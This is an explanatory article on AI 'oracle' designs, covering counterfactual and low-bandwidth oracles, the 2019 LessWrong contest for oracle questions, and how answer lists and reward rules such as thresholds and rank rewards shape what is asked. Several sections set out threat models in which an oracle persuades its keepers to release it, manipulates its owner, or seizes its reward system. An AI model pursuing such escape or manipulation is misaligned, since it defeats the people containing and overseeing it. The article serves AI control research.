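# Asking an AI oracle questions through a list of options and a reward

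## What is a non-counterfactual oracle, and why give it a list of answers?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The *Oracle AI* entry on the forum LessWrong credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term. Rubi and Johannes suggest in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that generative models, which produce text or images on request, can also count as oracles.

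A non-counterfactual oracle is scored on what happens in the real world, where people have read its answer and may have acted on it. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Xavier O'Rorke described a way of using such an oracle in "Good and safe uses of AI Oracles" (2017, revised 2018). People write a list of possible answers beforehand, the oracle picks one, and a rule fixed in advance determines its reward from later events. An answer in free text could tell people far more, but the list is meant to reduce the risks of letting a capable AI write whatever it likes.

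### Confinement, and the trouble with answers

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom assume that human intelligence is probably not an upper limit. A system far more intelligent than humans would have great power to direct the future, possibly towards flawed goals. Nobody had found a general way to get the goals right, so restricting the system to answering questions was a fallback. Armstrong's companion chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013), gives the reasons for this restriction.

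One reason is that a sealed computer with a text channel has far fewer ways to escape control than an AI with access to a factory. The other reason concerns what the builders would have to specify. Political and religious groups who each built an autonomous AI they regarded as safe would have to give it their own values, which conflict. If the same groups each built an oracle, they would all want the same thing, a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong infers that a safe oracle is much easier to specify than a safe agent, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, though he warns against taking the estimate too literally. The argument depends heavily on "answers accurately" being a simple requirement, which later work on oracles puts in doubt.

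The 2013 chapter *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* already gave reasons to doubt that a box would contain an oracle, since people act on the answers it gives them. An oracle could offer its keepers wealth or an end to disease, hide a flaw in a technology it designs for them, or become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. As evidence that argument alone can open the box, the chapter cites games in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and volunteers played its gatekeeper. Each volunteer stood to gain ten dollars by keeping him in, but three out of five let him out. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence about a guarded laboratory, though an AI might be more persuasive than a human.

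An answer can also change the world even when no one intends it to. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, calls an oracle that reports probabilities "performative" because the probability may change once people learn the answer and act on it. For example, a forecast of a bank run can start one. Heitzig does not regard this as a defect in itself, and it probably isn't one, since there would be little reason to ask for an answer that changed nothing. It becomes a problem when the system that chooses the answer also has something to gain from the change.

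### The escape model

Armstrong and O'Rorke model this worry as a small decision problem with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The reward is the number the oracle receives as its score. The expected reward of an output is the average of the rewards that might follow it, each weighted by its probability.

The oracle picks whichever of its possible outputs has the highest expected reward. At least one of these outputs would lead people to release the oracle, such as a message that persuades the reader to connect it to the internet, and the oracle is clever enough to find such an output. Once released, it can secure the highest possible reward, for instance by taking over the system that assigns the reward. An honest answer to an interesting question seldom has as high an expected reward, because interesting questions have uncertain answers. So the oracle picks the output that gets it released.

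Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that the best honest answer has a 90% chance of being correct, and that the persuasive message has a 97% chance of working and earns nothing if it fails. Then:

Honest answer: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

Persuasive message: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97

The oracle sends the message because it expects more reward from doing so than from answering honestly. It doesn't need malice or a wish for freedom. On harder questions, the message can succeed less often and still be the better choice. If the best honest answer is right only 60% of the time, a message that works 61% of the time is better.

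For a weak system, it is reasonable to doubt that any text would persuade a well-prepared reader, or that the oracle could find such a text. But a design that is safe under these pessimistic assumptions does not depend on anyone's guess about how persuasive a given system is. The assumption that the oracle would gain from being released is also more plausible than it sounds. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that training an oracle by human feedback teaches it which responses bring reward, and so teaches it to model the people who give that reward.

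### Two ways to change the sum

A designer can alter this calculation in two places: the reward that a dangerous output earns, and the set of outputs on offer.

The counterfactual oracle changes the reward. Now and then, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone and passes it only to an automatic scorer. This event is an erasure, and the oracle collects reward in no other case. A persuasive message is worthless to it, since in the episodes that count there is nobody to persuade. In the example above, the message now scores 0, because it is not a correct answer to the question, and the honest answer wins. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the effect as making the oracle compute the best prediction of a future in which nobody ever reads the answer. (That work also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system plans with, so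 that no real answer need go missing.)

The other remedy still ties the reward to the real world but restricts the possible answers. People write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that could lead to release, and the oracle must choose from it. The oracle still maximises its expected reward and would send the persuasive message if it could, but that message is not on the list. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this the low-bandwidth oracle because its choice can convey so little information. They also call it "on-policy", meaning that its reward depends on the answer it actually gives and the events that actually follow.

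The idea of limiting an oracle's output predates 2017. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had already considered an oracle with only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and judged that this would slow down any attempt at social engineering. It also noted that many short answers can add up to a secret message, and that even a permitted answer can steer people. The same chapter contains a forerunner of the unread answer, a proposal to make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people.

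A bookshop example illustrates the difference between the two designs. Each month the owner asks an oracle which of ten new novels will sell best, and puts its pick in the window. Without the window display, novel A would sell 300 copies and novel B 250. The display adds 200 copies to either. If the oracle picks A, A sells 500 and B 250, so the prediction is correct. If it picks B, B sells 450 and A 300, so the prediction is also correct. The answer "B" is self-confirming, meaning that it comes true because the oracle gave it.

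A non-counterfactual oracle is rewarded based on these real sales, including the effect of the window display, so it can predict correctly with either novel. To make the oracle counterfactual, the owner would draw lots and, in perhaps one month out of twenty, leave the prediction in a sealed envelope and the window empty. Only the sealed months would count toward the reward. "B" would now be wrong, and the oracle would say "A" every month, including the months when the owner reads the prediction. The oracle is called counterfactual because, in a normal month, the owner reads a prediction of what would have happened if nobody had seen it.

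Which design is better depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that a good prediction of a future risk defeats itself, because people hear it and prevent the harm. A non-counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded for real accuracy, loses reward by giving such a warning. A counterfactual oracle gains reward, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer, and in that case the harm does happen. But this scoring gives it no direct way to say what will happen once people follow its advice. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) acknowledges that its answer might mean nothing real to the people who asked, because it describes a world they do not live in. A non-counterfactual oracle describes the world they do live in, but its answers can be self-confirming.

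The risk is much higher without a list. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* attributes the danger to freedom of phrasing, because an oracle with enough of it may well find wording that makes its own answer come true. The bookshop's oracle can influence what people buy by choosing between A and B, but it cannot add a paragraph of praise that sends the whole town to the shop. Writing the list therefore affects safety, and whoever does it has to consider what each option would lead to as well as how it reads. A commenter on the contest page imagined a dangerous AI about to emerge elsewhere, with one option on the list that would stop it. If that AI would reward the oracle for letting it survive, the oracle would recommend a different option.

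### Why the reward must end with the episode

Both designs also need a time limit. An episode is the period from the question to the reward. *Contest* requires that the oracle runs once, that nobody asks it anything more before the episode ends, that the reward arrives by then, and that nothing that happens afterwards matters to the oracle.

A reader's objection under Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, which announced the 2017 work, shows what goes wrong if an oracle's reward isn't confined to the episode. A counterfactual oracle could answer every question with the message that gets it released. It would lose reward whenever an erasure hid the message, but eventually somebody would read it, and the oracle could then have all the reward it likes. Armstrong replied that the episode is over before anyone reads the message. If the answer stays hidden, the episode instead continues until the truth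 is known. An oracle whose reward is confined to the episode therefore gains nothing from a later release.

A non-counterfactual oracle cannot have this protection. Its reward depends on what people do with the answer, so its episode must continue after they read it. Since ending the episode cannot protect against the answer's influence, the list has to do so instead.

The oracle still needs the time limit, because without one it could pursue long-term plans even with a harmless list. Take an oracle that answers one question a year for ten years. In the first year it could choose an option that lowers its expected reward by 0.10 but leads people to ask slightly easier questions later, adding 0.05 in each of the nine remaining years. If it maximises the ten-year total, it chooses that option, because the later gains add up to 0.45, a net gain of 0.35. If each year is a separate episode, only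 the loss of 0.10 counts, so it does not choose that option. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had suggested milder measures for the same purpose, such as resetting the oracle after each run or making it discount future reward steeply. Discounting still gives later reward a small weight, which an episodic reward removes entirely.

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a reader asked whether the design simply assumes that the AI will play nice. Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can make it episodic, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training. That seems right about what the designers should specify, but it doesn't settle what a trained system will pursue. In the discussion below *Contest*, one participant objected to arguments of the form "the best way to get a high reward is to have this property, so the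 system will have it", and wanted reasons to think that training would find a system with the property. The case for the episodic oracle doesn't include such reasons, though its safety depends on them. Another commenter on the announcement doubted that the boundary would hold even for a perfectly episodic oracle, since it might treat its own choice as evidence that earlier oracles had chosen the same way and that one of them was already free to release it.

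Episodes also have a practical limitation. The reward has to arrive by the end of the episode, so people must be able to measure what they care about, or at least make a decent estimate of it, by then. An oracle with a one-year episode can choose a research team by the quality of its first year's work, but the reward can't take into account the work the team does in its tenth year.

### From three designs to a contest for questions

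Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, posted a first draft of the 2017 paper under the same title. It described a "Counterfactually Unread Agent", a "Verified Selective Agent" and a "Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent", and concluded that the first two would survive a slightly imperfect implementation but the third would not. The 2017 paper presents two designs, the counterfactual oracle and the oracle with limited output. It also recasts the safety problem in cryptographic terms, where Alice wants her question answered without the oracle passing a secret to an eavesdropper, Eve.

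By 2019 the open problem was what to ask. Both designs limit which questions people can ask, and neither lets them clarify a vague question by discussing it with the oracle. *Contest* offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful: $350 for the best question for each type of oracle, and $300 to share among other interesting entries. Entries closed at the end of August. After seeing some early submissions, Armstrong also required entrants to state how long the episode would last and how the outcome would be calculated.

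## How do a list and a reward together make a question?

A low-bandwidth oracle doesn't need a question in words, such as "which of these companies should I buy?", which leaves the listener to guess what the speaker would count as a good answer. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke instead define the question with a list of permitted answers, L, and a reward function, R. L partly defines the question by fixing what the oracle can say, but most of the definition comes from R, which scores the chosen answer by later events.

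Write o for an option on the list and w for the events that affect the reward. The oracle then chooses

the option o in L with the highest expected value of R(o, w), given that the oracle answers o.

Changing either the list or the reward changes the question. In the discussion of *Contest*, one commenter defined a question as "a schema with a blank to be filled in by the answerer". By this definition, the list contains everything that may fill the blank, and the reward is the schema.

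### One list, three questions

Suppose an oracle's owner gives it a list of three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and will reward it in a year's time. To keep the sums short, each share price can change in only two ways, which the oracle thinks equally likely. The owner is sure that Cedar is about to go bankrupt, while the oracle expects it to survive. The owner could attach any of these rewards to the list:

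- Largest gain: the percentage change in the chosen company's share price.
- Smallest loss: minus the percentage fall in the price, or 0 if the price rises.
- Greatest surprise: a mark from 0 to 10 that the owner gives at the end of the year for how surprising the company's year was.

| Company | Possible price changes | Expected reward, largest gain | Expected reward, smallest loss | Expected reward, greatest surprise |
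|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | +60% or −30% | 15 | −15 | 3 |
| Birch | +8% or +2% | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Cedar | +10% or −10% | 0 | −5 | 8 |

The oracle answers "Alder" with the first reward, "Birch" with the second and "Cedar" with the third, though its beliefs about the companies stay the same. Someone who took "Cedar" as investment advice would buy a share with an expected gain of zero. The second reward has to ignore rises, or it would be the same as the first. For the third, the oracle has to predict the mark the owner will give after reading its answer, and reading the answer may itself reduce the surprise. Armstrong and O'Rorke's example also uses a list of companies, but it bases the reward on the chosen company's finishing rank, which makes another question.

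Some contest entrants changed their question without seeming to notice. One proposed commissioning several screenplays to raise public support for research into life extension, and asking the oracle which would have the most impact. The reward would depend on either box-office receipts or the change in opinion polls. The entrant offered these as two ways to score the same question, but a film can sell many tickets and may still not change anyone's opinion.

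An entry by James Miller had the oracle pick up to seven substances from a list of elements and compounds, with a percentage for each. People would try to make a new material from the recipe and auction the rights to it, and the oracle would get a higher reward for a higher price. Donald Hobson replied in *Contest* that the oracle should invent something obviously very dangerous, so that several governments would bid to keep it from one another. Miller presumably hoped for a useful material, but the reward makes the question "which recipe would fetch the most at auction?", and Hobson's dangerous material is a good answer to that.

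### What people do with the answer

The reward often depends on what people do after they get the answer. In Wei Dai's contest entry "Bug Finder", for example, people first write a list that pairs each location in a program with each type of bug, such as a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The oracle picks one pair. A group of experts then searches that location for that type of bug, the oracle receives a reward based on how serious a bug they find, and the episode ends.

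Because the reward depends on what the experts find, the oracle is really being asked where to find the most serious bug that these experts will recognise. A flaw too subtle for them earns no reward, so the oracle would do better to name a lesser one that they will recognise. An owner who only wants to mend the program may not mind, since nobody can mend a bug they cannot see. An owner who fears attackers cleverer than the experts needs a different question, because those attackers could exploit flaws that the experts would miss.

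The same thing happens in Wei Dai's "Pre-Crime 2", one of the two winning low-bandwidth entries that Armstrong announced in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. It asks the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. Each option combines a coordinate on Earth with a place to look there, such as "basement" or "browser history". Investigators search that place and, if they find enough evidence, search the people it implicates more intrusively. The reward depends on the seriousness of the crime they detect in this second search. The oracle would therefore get no reward for a terrible plot that left too little evidence at any one place to justify the second search. Wei Dai remarked that the scheme could support a "minimally intrusive police state". The list would also be long, with about 1.5 billion options if it had one coordinate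 for each square kilometre of land and ten places to look at each.

The other winner, William_S's "Plan Criticism", starts from a plan to build an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what people intend. People list lines of thought about the plan, such as open questions, failure modes and criticisms. The oracle picks one, and people spend a fixed period on it and on another chosen at random. The oracle gets the reward if they judge its choice more useful. William_S counts a line of thought that exposes a fatal problem as very useful. This entry seems to fit the design better than the crime entry, because people could write a list of twenty or thirty criticisms and read all of it before the oracle runs.

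The two shared the $350 low-bandwidth prize. Wei Dai also won the $350 prize for counterfactual questions, for entries that mostly had the oracle predict what people would have produced by their own work. Armstrong gave $150 of the remaining $300 to cousin_it for finding a flaw in using several oracles whose prediction periods overlap. The forum user evhub received $50 for a scheme in which a person answers a hard question by consulting the oracle on parts of it, and paulfchristiano received $50 for a critique of that scheme. Gurkenglas received $25 for an idea about measuring how predictable history was, and romeostevensit received $25 for a list of issues with oracles.

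Some questions can be scored without anyone acting on the answer. Share prices appear whether or not anyone buys, so an owner can use the published prices to set the reward for a stock prediction. Wei Dai's "Consequentialist", by contrast, depends on people acting. Its options are courses of action, people carry out the one the oracle picks, and judges later score the consequences. Wei Dai noted that this more or less included all of his other low-bandwidth entries. Searching a basement or a line of code, for example, is also a course of action.

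### Yes, no and a threshold

Two options are enough for a precise question. One contest entrant proposed asking whether an earthquake of a given magnitude would strike a given area within a given period. The owner chooses a probability p beforehand. If the oracle answers "no" or takes too long, the owner shuts it down without reward. If it answers "yes", the owner waits until the period ends. The oracle then receives 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happened and −1 if it did not.

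Let q be the probability that the oracle gives to the earthquake. Then:

Expected reward of "yes" = q × (1/p − 1) + (1 − q) × (−1)

= q/p − q − 1 + q

= q/p − 1

Since "no" always earns 0, "yes" is the better answer when q/p − 1 is above zero, which happens when q is greater than p. If the owner sets p at 0.2, a correct "yes" earns 4 and a false alarm earns −1. An oracle that puts the chance of an earthquake at 30% expects 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 from "yes", so it answers "yes". At 10% it expects 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so it answers "no".

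Here, "no" means only that the oracle assigns an earthquake a probability below 20% (or exactly 20%, when both answers have the same expected reward). In ordinary speech, "no" would be a forecast that there won't be an earthquake, but an earthquake the next day would not make the oracle's answer wrong. If the owner had set p at 0.9, the oracle could answer "no" while assigning an earthquake a probability of 85%, and anyone who relied on that answer without knowing p could be in serious trouble.

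The owner can work out p from what they plan to do. Suppose evacuating a town costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of harm if the earthquake came. An evacuation gains £19 million if the earthquake happens and loses £1 million if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an earthquake is above 1 in 20. Setting p at 0.05 gives rewards of 19 and −1, which match the town's gain and loss in millions. Another of Wei Dai's entries, "Evacuation!", leaves out the threshold and rewards the oracle by the actual costs and benefits of the evacuation it suggests. For a single town, both rewards lead to the same answer if the estimates of harm are right.

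*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a version of this rule for testing language models, the systems behind chatbots. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner requires. At t = 0.5 a mistake loses 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. Multiplying each of the earthquake rewards by p/(1 − p) gives these scores, with p in place of t. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which answer is best.

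### Stating the reward, or leaving the oracle to infer it

The owner can describe the reward in a message sent to the oracle with the list. Armstrong and O'Rorke think a skilled enough oracle would not need the message, because it could deduce what the owner is aiming for. They compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system observes people and infers the reward they are pursuing.

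An inferred reward lets people ask for things they cannot define. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe such goals as "I'll know it works when I see it". If the oracle can predict how the owner will score each outcome, it can choose well even though nobody has written the standard down. Armstrong posted a sample entry during the contest to illustrate the format, without claiming it was a good question. In it, the oracle picks which of his friends will surprise him most in the next two weeks. Armstrong then decides who did, and the oracle loses a point if it picked somebody else. He wanted partly to find out what he meant by "surprise". He also addresses the worry that an AI might end up shaping that meaning, answering that a choice among so few friends gives it only about three bits of influence, or roughly eight options.

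The oracle aims for the score that people will give, which may differ from the score they would give if they knew more. Another entrant proposed splitting a technical text on AI alignment into paragraphs and having the oracle pick the one most worth further thought. Researchers would study it for perhaps three months and then rate their progress. The entrant conceded that this would maximise apparent rather than actual insight, and someone who replied agreed that the problem would remain until somebody could measure actual insight. A stated reward of "insight, as rated by the researchers" would have the same weakness, but anyone could read it and notice the problem before the oracle ran. They may have no text to check if the reward is inferred.

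Like training on human feedback, having to infer the reward leads the oracle to model its owner, which could help it manipulate the owner. Stating the reward doesn't remove this concern if a person still decides the score, because the oracle receives the score the owner enters, which may differ from what the message promised. If the owner promises to reward accuracy but in practice gives higher scores to welcome news, an oracle that can predict this will choose welcome news.

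Many of the better entries combine the two methods. In Wei Dai's "Overlooked Comment", the options are all the existing comments on LessWrong. Judges see the oracle's pick mixed with a few random comments, without knowing which one it picked, and say how much karma (the score from readers' votes) each deserves. The reward is the judges' average for the chosen comment minus its actual karma. This defines "overlooked" explicitly, so the oracle only has to infer what the judges will think of a comment.

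Experiments with language models give some idea of how well a system acts on a threshold, whether or not the threshold is stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, on questions that it could answer or decline. With no stated threshold, the model was as likely to decline as to answer at a confidence of 38.6%, which is far too low for a user who needs nine answers in ten to be right. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model followed it imperfectly because it gave too little weight to its own confidence. If the threshold rose by 10 percentage points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 points for it to be equally likely to answer.

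Training can improve on this, but a fixed penalty for errors teaches a model only one attitude to risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aimed to train a single model to follow any target the user put in the prompt. It found that the learning signal could depend on the proportion of attempts that earned each of two rewards, and hardly at all on the sizes of the rewards. This is a problem because the sizes set the threshold. In the earthquake example, rewards of 4 and −1 set it at 20%, while 1 and −1 set it at 50%. Varying the target on a schedule during training solved the problem, and one model learned to behave differently for different targets.

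### Entries that left something out

Six days before the deadline, Armstrong (2019) warned in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* that some entrants clearly had not understood the designs. He reminded them that every question needed an automated way to check the answer. This requirement seems too strict for a low-bandwidth oracle if "automated" means "without people", since both winning entries relied on human judgement. A checking procedure that people have set in advance appears to be enough.

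Entrants most often left out the list. One sent a series of questions, including "Which global risk is neglected?" and how to win the prize, and set a limit of 100 words on some of them. Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle couldn't be asked any of these, because it needs a list of answers. A word limit can't replace the list, because even a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10 to the power of 400 strings of 100 words, and some of those could be the persuasive message that the list is meant to exclude.

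Other entries had options but no way to score them. One entrant listed a few explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens, and suggested that a false answer would fit the evidence less well over time, but gave no date by which anyone would know. The same entrant also asked which molecule first copied itself on Earth, and thought the answer would be easy to verify in a laboratory. But an experiment can show that a molecule copies itself without showing that it was the first. Armstrong replied by repeating the requirement for an episode length and a calculated outcome.

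A yes-or-no question can have the same fault. Someone proposed asking the oracle whether to release another AI that its makers believed was aligned. A commenter objected that this treated the oracle as a friendly AI "with a bad output cable", as though it already intended to tell the truth and was limited only in how much it could say. There was no obvious way to reward correct judgements about friendliness, so the oracle might approve an AI that met the reward criteria but was still unfriendly.

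Scoring can also be too easy. One entrant suggested having an oracle guess the lost passwords of bitcoin wallets, with a computer copying each guess into the wallet so that nobody would read it. Armstrong accepted the entry as in the spirit of the design, though the oracle would generate the password rather than choose it from a list. Another commenter asked why people who could give the oracle a list of passwords couldn't try them all themselves. An oracle with a list is useful only when testing every option is impractical, as with a thousand research projects or every line of a large program.

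Dates need as much care as options. In Armstrong's sample entry on shares, the question is which of a thousand companies will rise most over the week, but the ranking uses percentage increase at the end of the month. Suppose one company is up 10% after a week and 4% after a month, while another is up 2% and then 12%. If the ranking covers the whole month, the oracle names the second company, even though the question is about the week. A question about prisons also has two dates, but for a better reason. The oracle picks, from a list of companies that run prisons, the one whose prisoners will do least harm by reoffending over the next four years. The score comes after eight years and covers everyone released in the first four, so even the last person released has four years in which to reoffend, though the first has eight.

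A designer therefore has several choices to make before the oracle runs. The table shows how two of the contest entries handle them. Both entries leave some of the choices to the owner.

| What the designer must fix | "Plan Criticism" | Earthquake question |
|---|---|---|
| The options | Lines of thought about the plan | "Yes" and "no" |
| What people do after each answer | Think about the chosen line and one other | Shut the oracle down after "no"; otherwise not stated |
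| What they observe | How useful each line of thought was | Whether an earthquake of the stated size struck the area in time |
| Who or what decides the score | People's judgement; the judges are not named | The record of earthquakes |
| The reward in each case | A reward if the oracle's choice wins; amount not stated | 1/p − 1, −1 or 0, with p for the owner to choose |
| What happens if no answer comes | Not stated | Shutdown without reward |
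| When the episode ends | After a period that the owner chooses | At once after "no"; after "yes", when the forecast period is over |
| What the oracle must infer | What the judges will find useful | Nothing about the owner's tastes |

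## What does a reward based on rank make the oracle choose?

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example with a list of companies, the owner waits until the end of the year, puts all the companies in order of share performance and looks up the place of the one the oracle chose. If r(o) is that place, with 1 for the best, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of options on the list. When the future is uncertain, the company with the highest expected reward may not be the one an investor would want. An oracle whose answer people act on could also improve its place by lifting its choice or pushing down the rivals, but the examples below assume that the answer changes nothing.

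### From finishing place to reward

For a list of five, the formula gives these rewards:

| Finishing place | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | (5 − 1) / 4 | 1 |
| 2nd | (5 − 2) / 4 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | (5 − 3) / 4 | 0.5 |
| 4th | (5 − 4) / 4 | 0.25 |
| 5th | (5 − 5) / 4 | 0 |

Every place lost costs the same amount, 1/(|L| − 1). Falling from first to second costs no more than falling from fourth to fifth.

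Armstrong's sample entry in *Contest*, with its list of a thousand companies, has a simpler rule. The oracle receives a loss, a score that it tries to keep low, equal to the rank of the company it selected. This leads to the same choice. The size of the list is fixed, so the expected reward depends only on the expected place, and the option with the lowest expected place has the highest expected reward. A company with an expected place of 200 has an expected loss of 200 and an expected reward of 800/999, or about 0.80, while one with an expected place of 300 has an expected loss of 300 and an expected reward of about 0.70. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer note the same equivalence for voting in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, where giving candidates −1, −2, −3 and so on for their places elects the same winner as giving them n − 1, n − 2, down to 0.

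The two versions lead to different choices if the oracle can decline to answer and receive zero. On the 0-to-1 scale, zero is the worst reward, so the oracle has no reason to decline. If the loss is the rank itself, the oracle does better by declining than by giving any answer, because even the winning company brings a loss of 1. An owner who uses this loss therefore has to set a loss for declining, and it should be at least the number of companies on the list.

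### The chance of beating a random rival

An option that finishes in place r beats |L| − r of its |L| − 1 rivals, so its reward is the share of its rivals that it beats. For example, the third of five options beats two of its four rivals and earns 0.5.

Before the result is in, the oracle can only work with chances. The expected number of rivals an option beats is the sum of its chances of beating each one, so

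expected R(o) = [P(o beats rival 1) + P(o beats rival 2) + … ] / (|L| − 1)

with one term for each rival. This is the average of the option's chances against its rivals, which is also its chance of beating a single rival drawn at random from the list. If an option has chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 against its four rivals, they add up to 2.6, and its expected reward is 0.65. So the question that the owner has really asked is "which of these is most likely to beat another one picked at random?"

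Researchers also use this quantity for other purposes. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) uses the same formula to score items when ranking them from comparisons that are sometimes wrong. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) applies it to a planning program that can rank results but not measure how far apart they are. The program estimates each action's chance of beating a random alternative.

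*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* traces the score to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate below it on each ballot. In the oracle's case, each possible future corresponds to a ballot that lists the options from best outcome to worst, and ballots for likelier futures count for more. The option with the most points is the one with the highest expected rank reward. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also uses the Borda count, which it defines as an item's average probability of winning against all the others.

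Tideman (1987) reports in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* that Borda justified the rule on the grounds that each candidate below a given one should add equally to the estimate of its merit. For the oracle, beating the weakest company on the list therefore counts as much as beating the second strongest. This assumption is strange for someone choosing a single investment, and most of the oddities of rank rewards follow from it.

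In standard decision theory, a person gives each outcome a value, its utility, and picks the gamble with the highest average utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) show in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that this average can be read as the probability that the gamble outperforms another, independent gamble. By the same equivalence, an oracle rewarded by rank treats risk like an investor for whom the utility of a gain is the share of rivals likely to fall short of it. An extra percentage point is worth a lot where many rivals finish close together and nothing where there are no rivals to overtake, so the oracle is indifferent between a gain of 50% and one of 500% if either would certainly come first.

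This reading requires independence, as the same two economists make clear in a later paper on ranking options by their chance of beating a benchmark (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, 2005). Shares on the same exchange seldom move independently. Suppose that two shares are each equally likely to rise or fall by about 10%, and that one of them gains 0.1 percentage points more than the other when it rises and loses 0.1 points less when it falls. If they always rise and fall together, the better share wins every time. If they move independently, it wins three times in four, losing only when it falls and the other rises. Its expected gain is the same either way, but its expected rank reward in a list of these two shares is 1 if they move together and 0.75 if they move independently.

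### Three shares over ten possible weeks

Suppose an oracle has to choose one of three shares for the coming week and considers ten outcomes equally likely. Share A gains 4% in all ten. Share B doubles in one and doesn't change in the other nine. Share C gains 5% in five and loses 10% in the other five, including the one in which B doubles.

| Number of weeks | A | B | C | Finishing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
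| 5 | +4% | 0% | +5% | C, A, B |
| 4 | +4% | 0% | −10% | A, B, C |
| 1 | +4% | +100% | −10% | B, A, C |

With three options, first place earns 1, second 0.5 and third 0. The expected rewards are:

A: (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7

B: (5 × 0 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.3

C: (5 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.5

The oracle chooses A. Counting Borda points gives the same order, with 14 for A, 10 for C and 6 for B.

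Other rewards lead to other choices. The owner could use the percentage gain itself, or an all-or-nothing reward that is 1 if the chosen share comes first and 0 otherwise, much like the loss in Armstrong's sample question about his most surprising friend. Armstrong and O'Rorke also suggest 1/r(o) for an owner who cares more about which share comes top. This reward is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.33 for third.

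| Reward | A | B | C | Oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A |
| Percentage gain | 4 | 10 | −2.5 | B |
| All-or-nothing | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | C |
| 1/r(o) | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.67 | A |

Someone who makes a small bet like this every week, and can wait for the good week, should want B. C is the right answer for a competition to name the week's winner, but anyone who bought it would lose 2.5% on average. A is never a spectacular choice, but it beats B in nine weeks and C in five, so it ranks above a random rival 70% of the time. With 1/r(o), A's average reward is only slightly higher than C's.

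B does badly under the rank reward because its one good week can lift it only to first place. If it gained 1,000% in that week instead of 100%, its average gain would rise from 10% to 100%, but its expected rank reward would still be 0.3. Ignoring the size of the gain is a serious loss of information if the figures are right, but a useful protection against errors in them. If a misplaced decimal point turned a gain of 4% into one of 400%, a reward based on percentage gain would be multiplied by a hundred, while under a rank reward the share could at most move to first place.

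Losses are a greater worry than gains. Consider a list with only two shares, A and a new one, K, which gains 4.1% in nine of the ten weeks and becomes worthless in the tenth. K beats A nine times out of ten, by a tenth of a percentage point, so its expected rank reward is 0.9 and A's is 0.1. The oracle chooses K, whose average result is a loss of 6.3%. An owner who couldn't afford to lose the money would have to leave shares like K off the list, which means recognising them beforehand, or use a reward that takes account of the size of a loss. (Rewards proportional to value do this, and there are theorems about what they achieve.)

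Rank has some advantages. The scale runs from 0 to 1 whatever the list contains, so the owner knows in advance the most that any answer can earn. Rank also has no units, and the formula uses only the order of the options. A panel that could not say how many points a research result is worth may still be able to put ten results in order. For shares, a rise or fall of the whole market doesn't affect the ranking. If every price falls by an extra 20 percentage points in the same week, no company changes place, and the oracle's reward still reflects how well it chose.

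The last of these has a drawback for an owner who is free not to invest. In a week when every share falls, the one that falls least earns the full reward of 1, and the oracle's answer doesn't show that buying any of them would lose money. The owner can add "keep the money in cash" to the list, with a gain of 0%, but the oracle names it only if cash is more likely than any of the shares to beat a random rival. The option most likely to do that isn't always the best place for the money.

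### When another option changes the answer

The random rival comes from the list, so changing the list can change which option does best against it. Suppose share X does better than share Y in six weeks out of ten. If only these two are on the list, X has an expected rank reward of 0.6 and Y has 0.4, so the oracle chooses X.

If we add a third share, Z, which always finishes just below Y, the order is X, Y, Z in the six weeks when X beats Y, and Y, Z, X in the other four.

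X: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Y: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

Z: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

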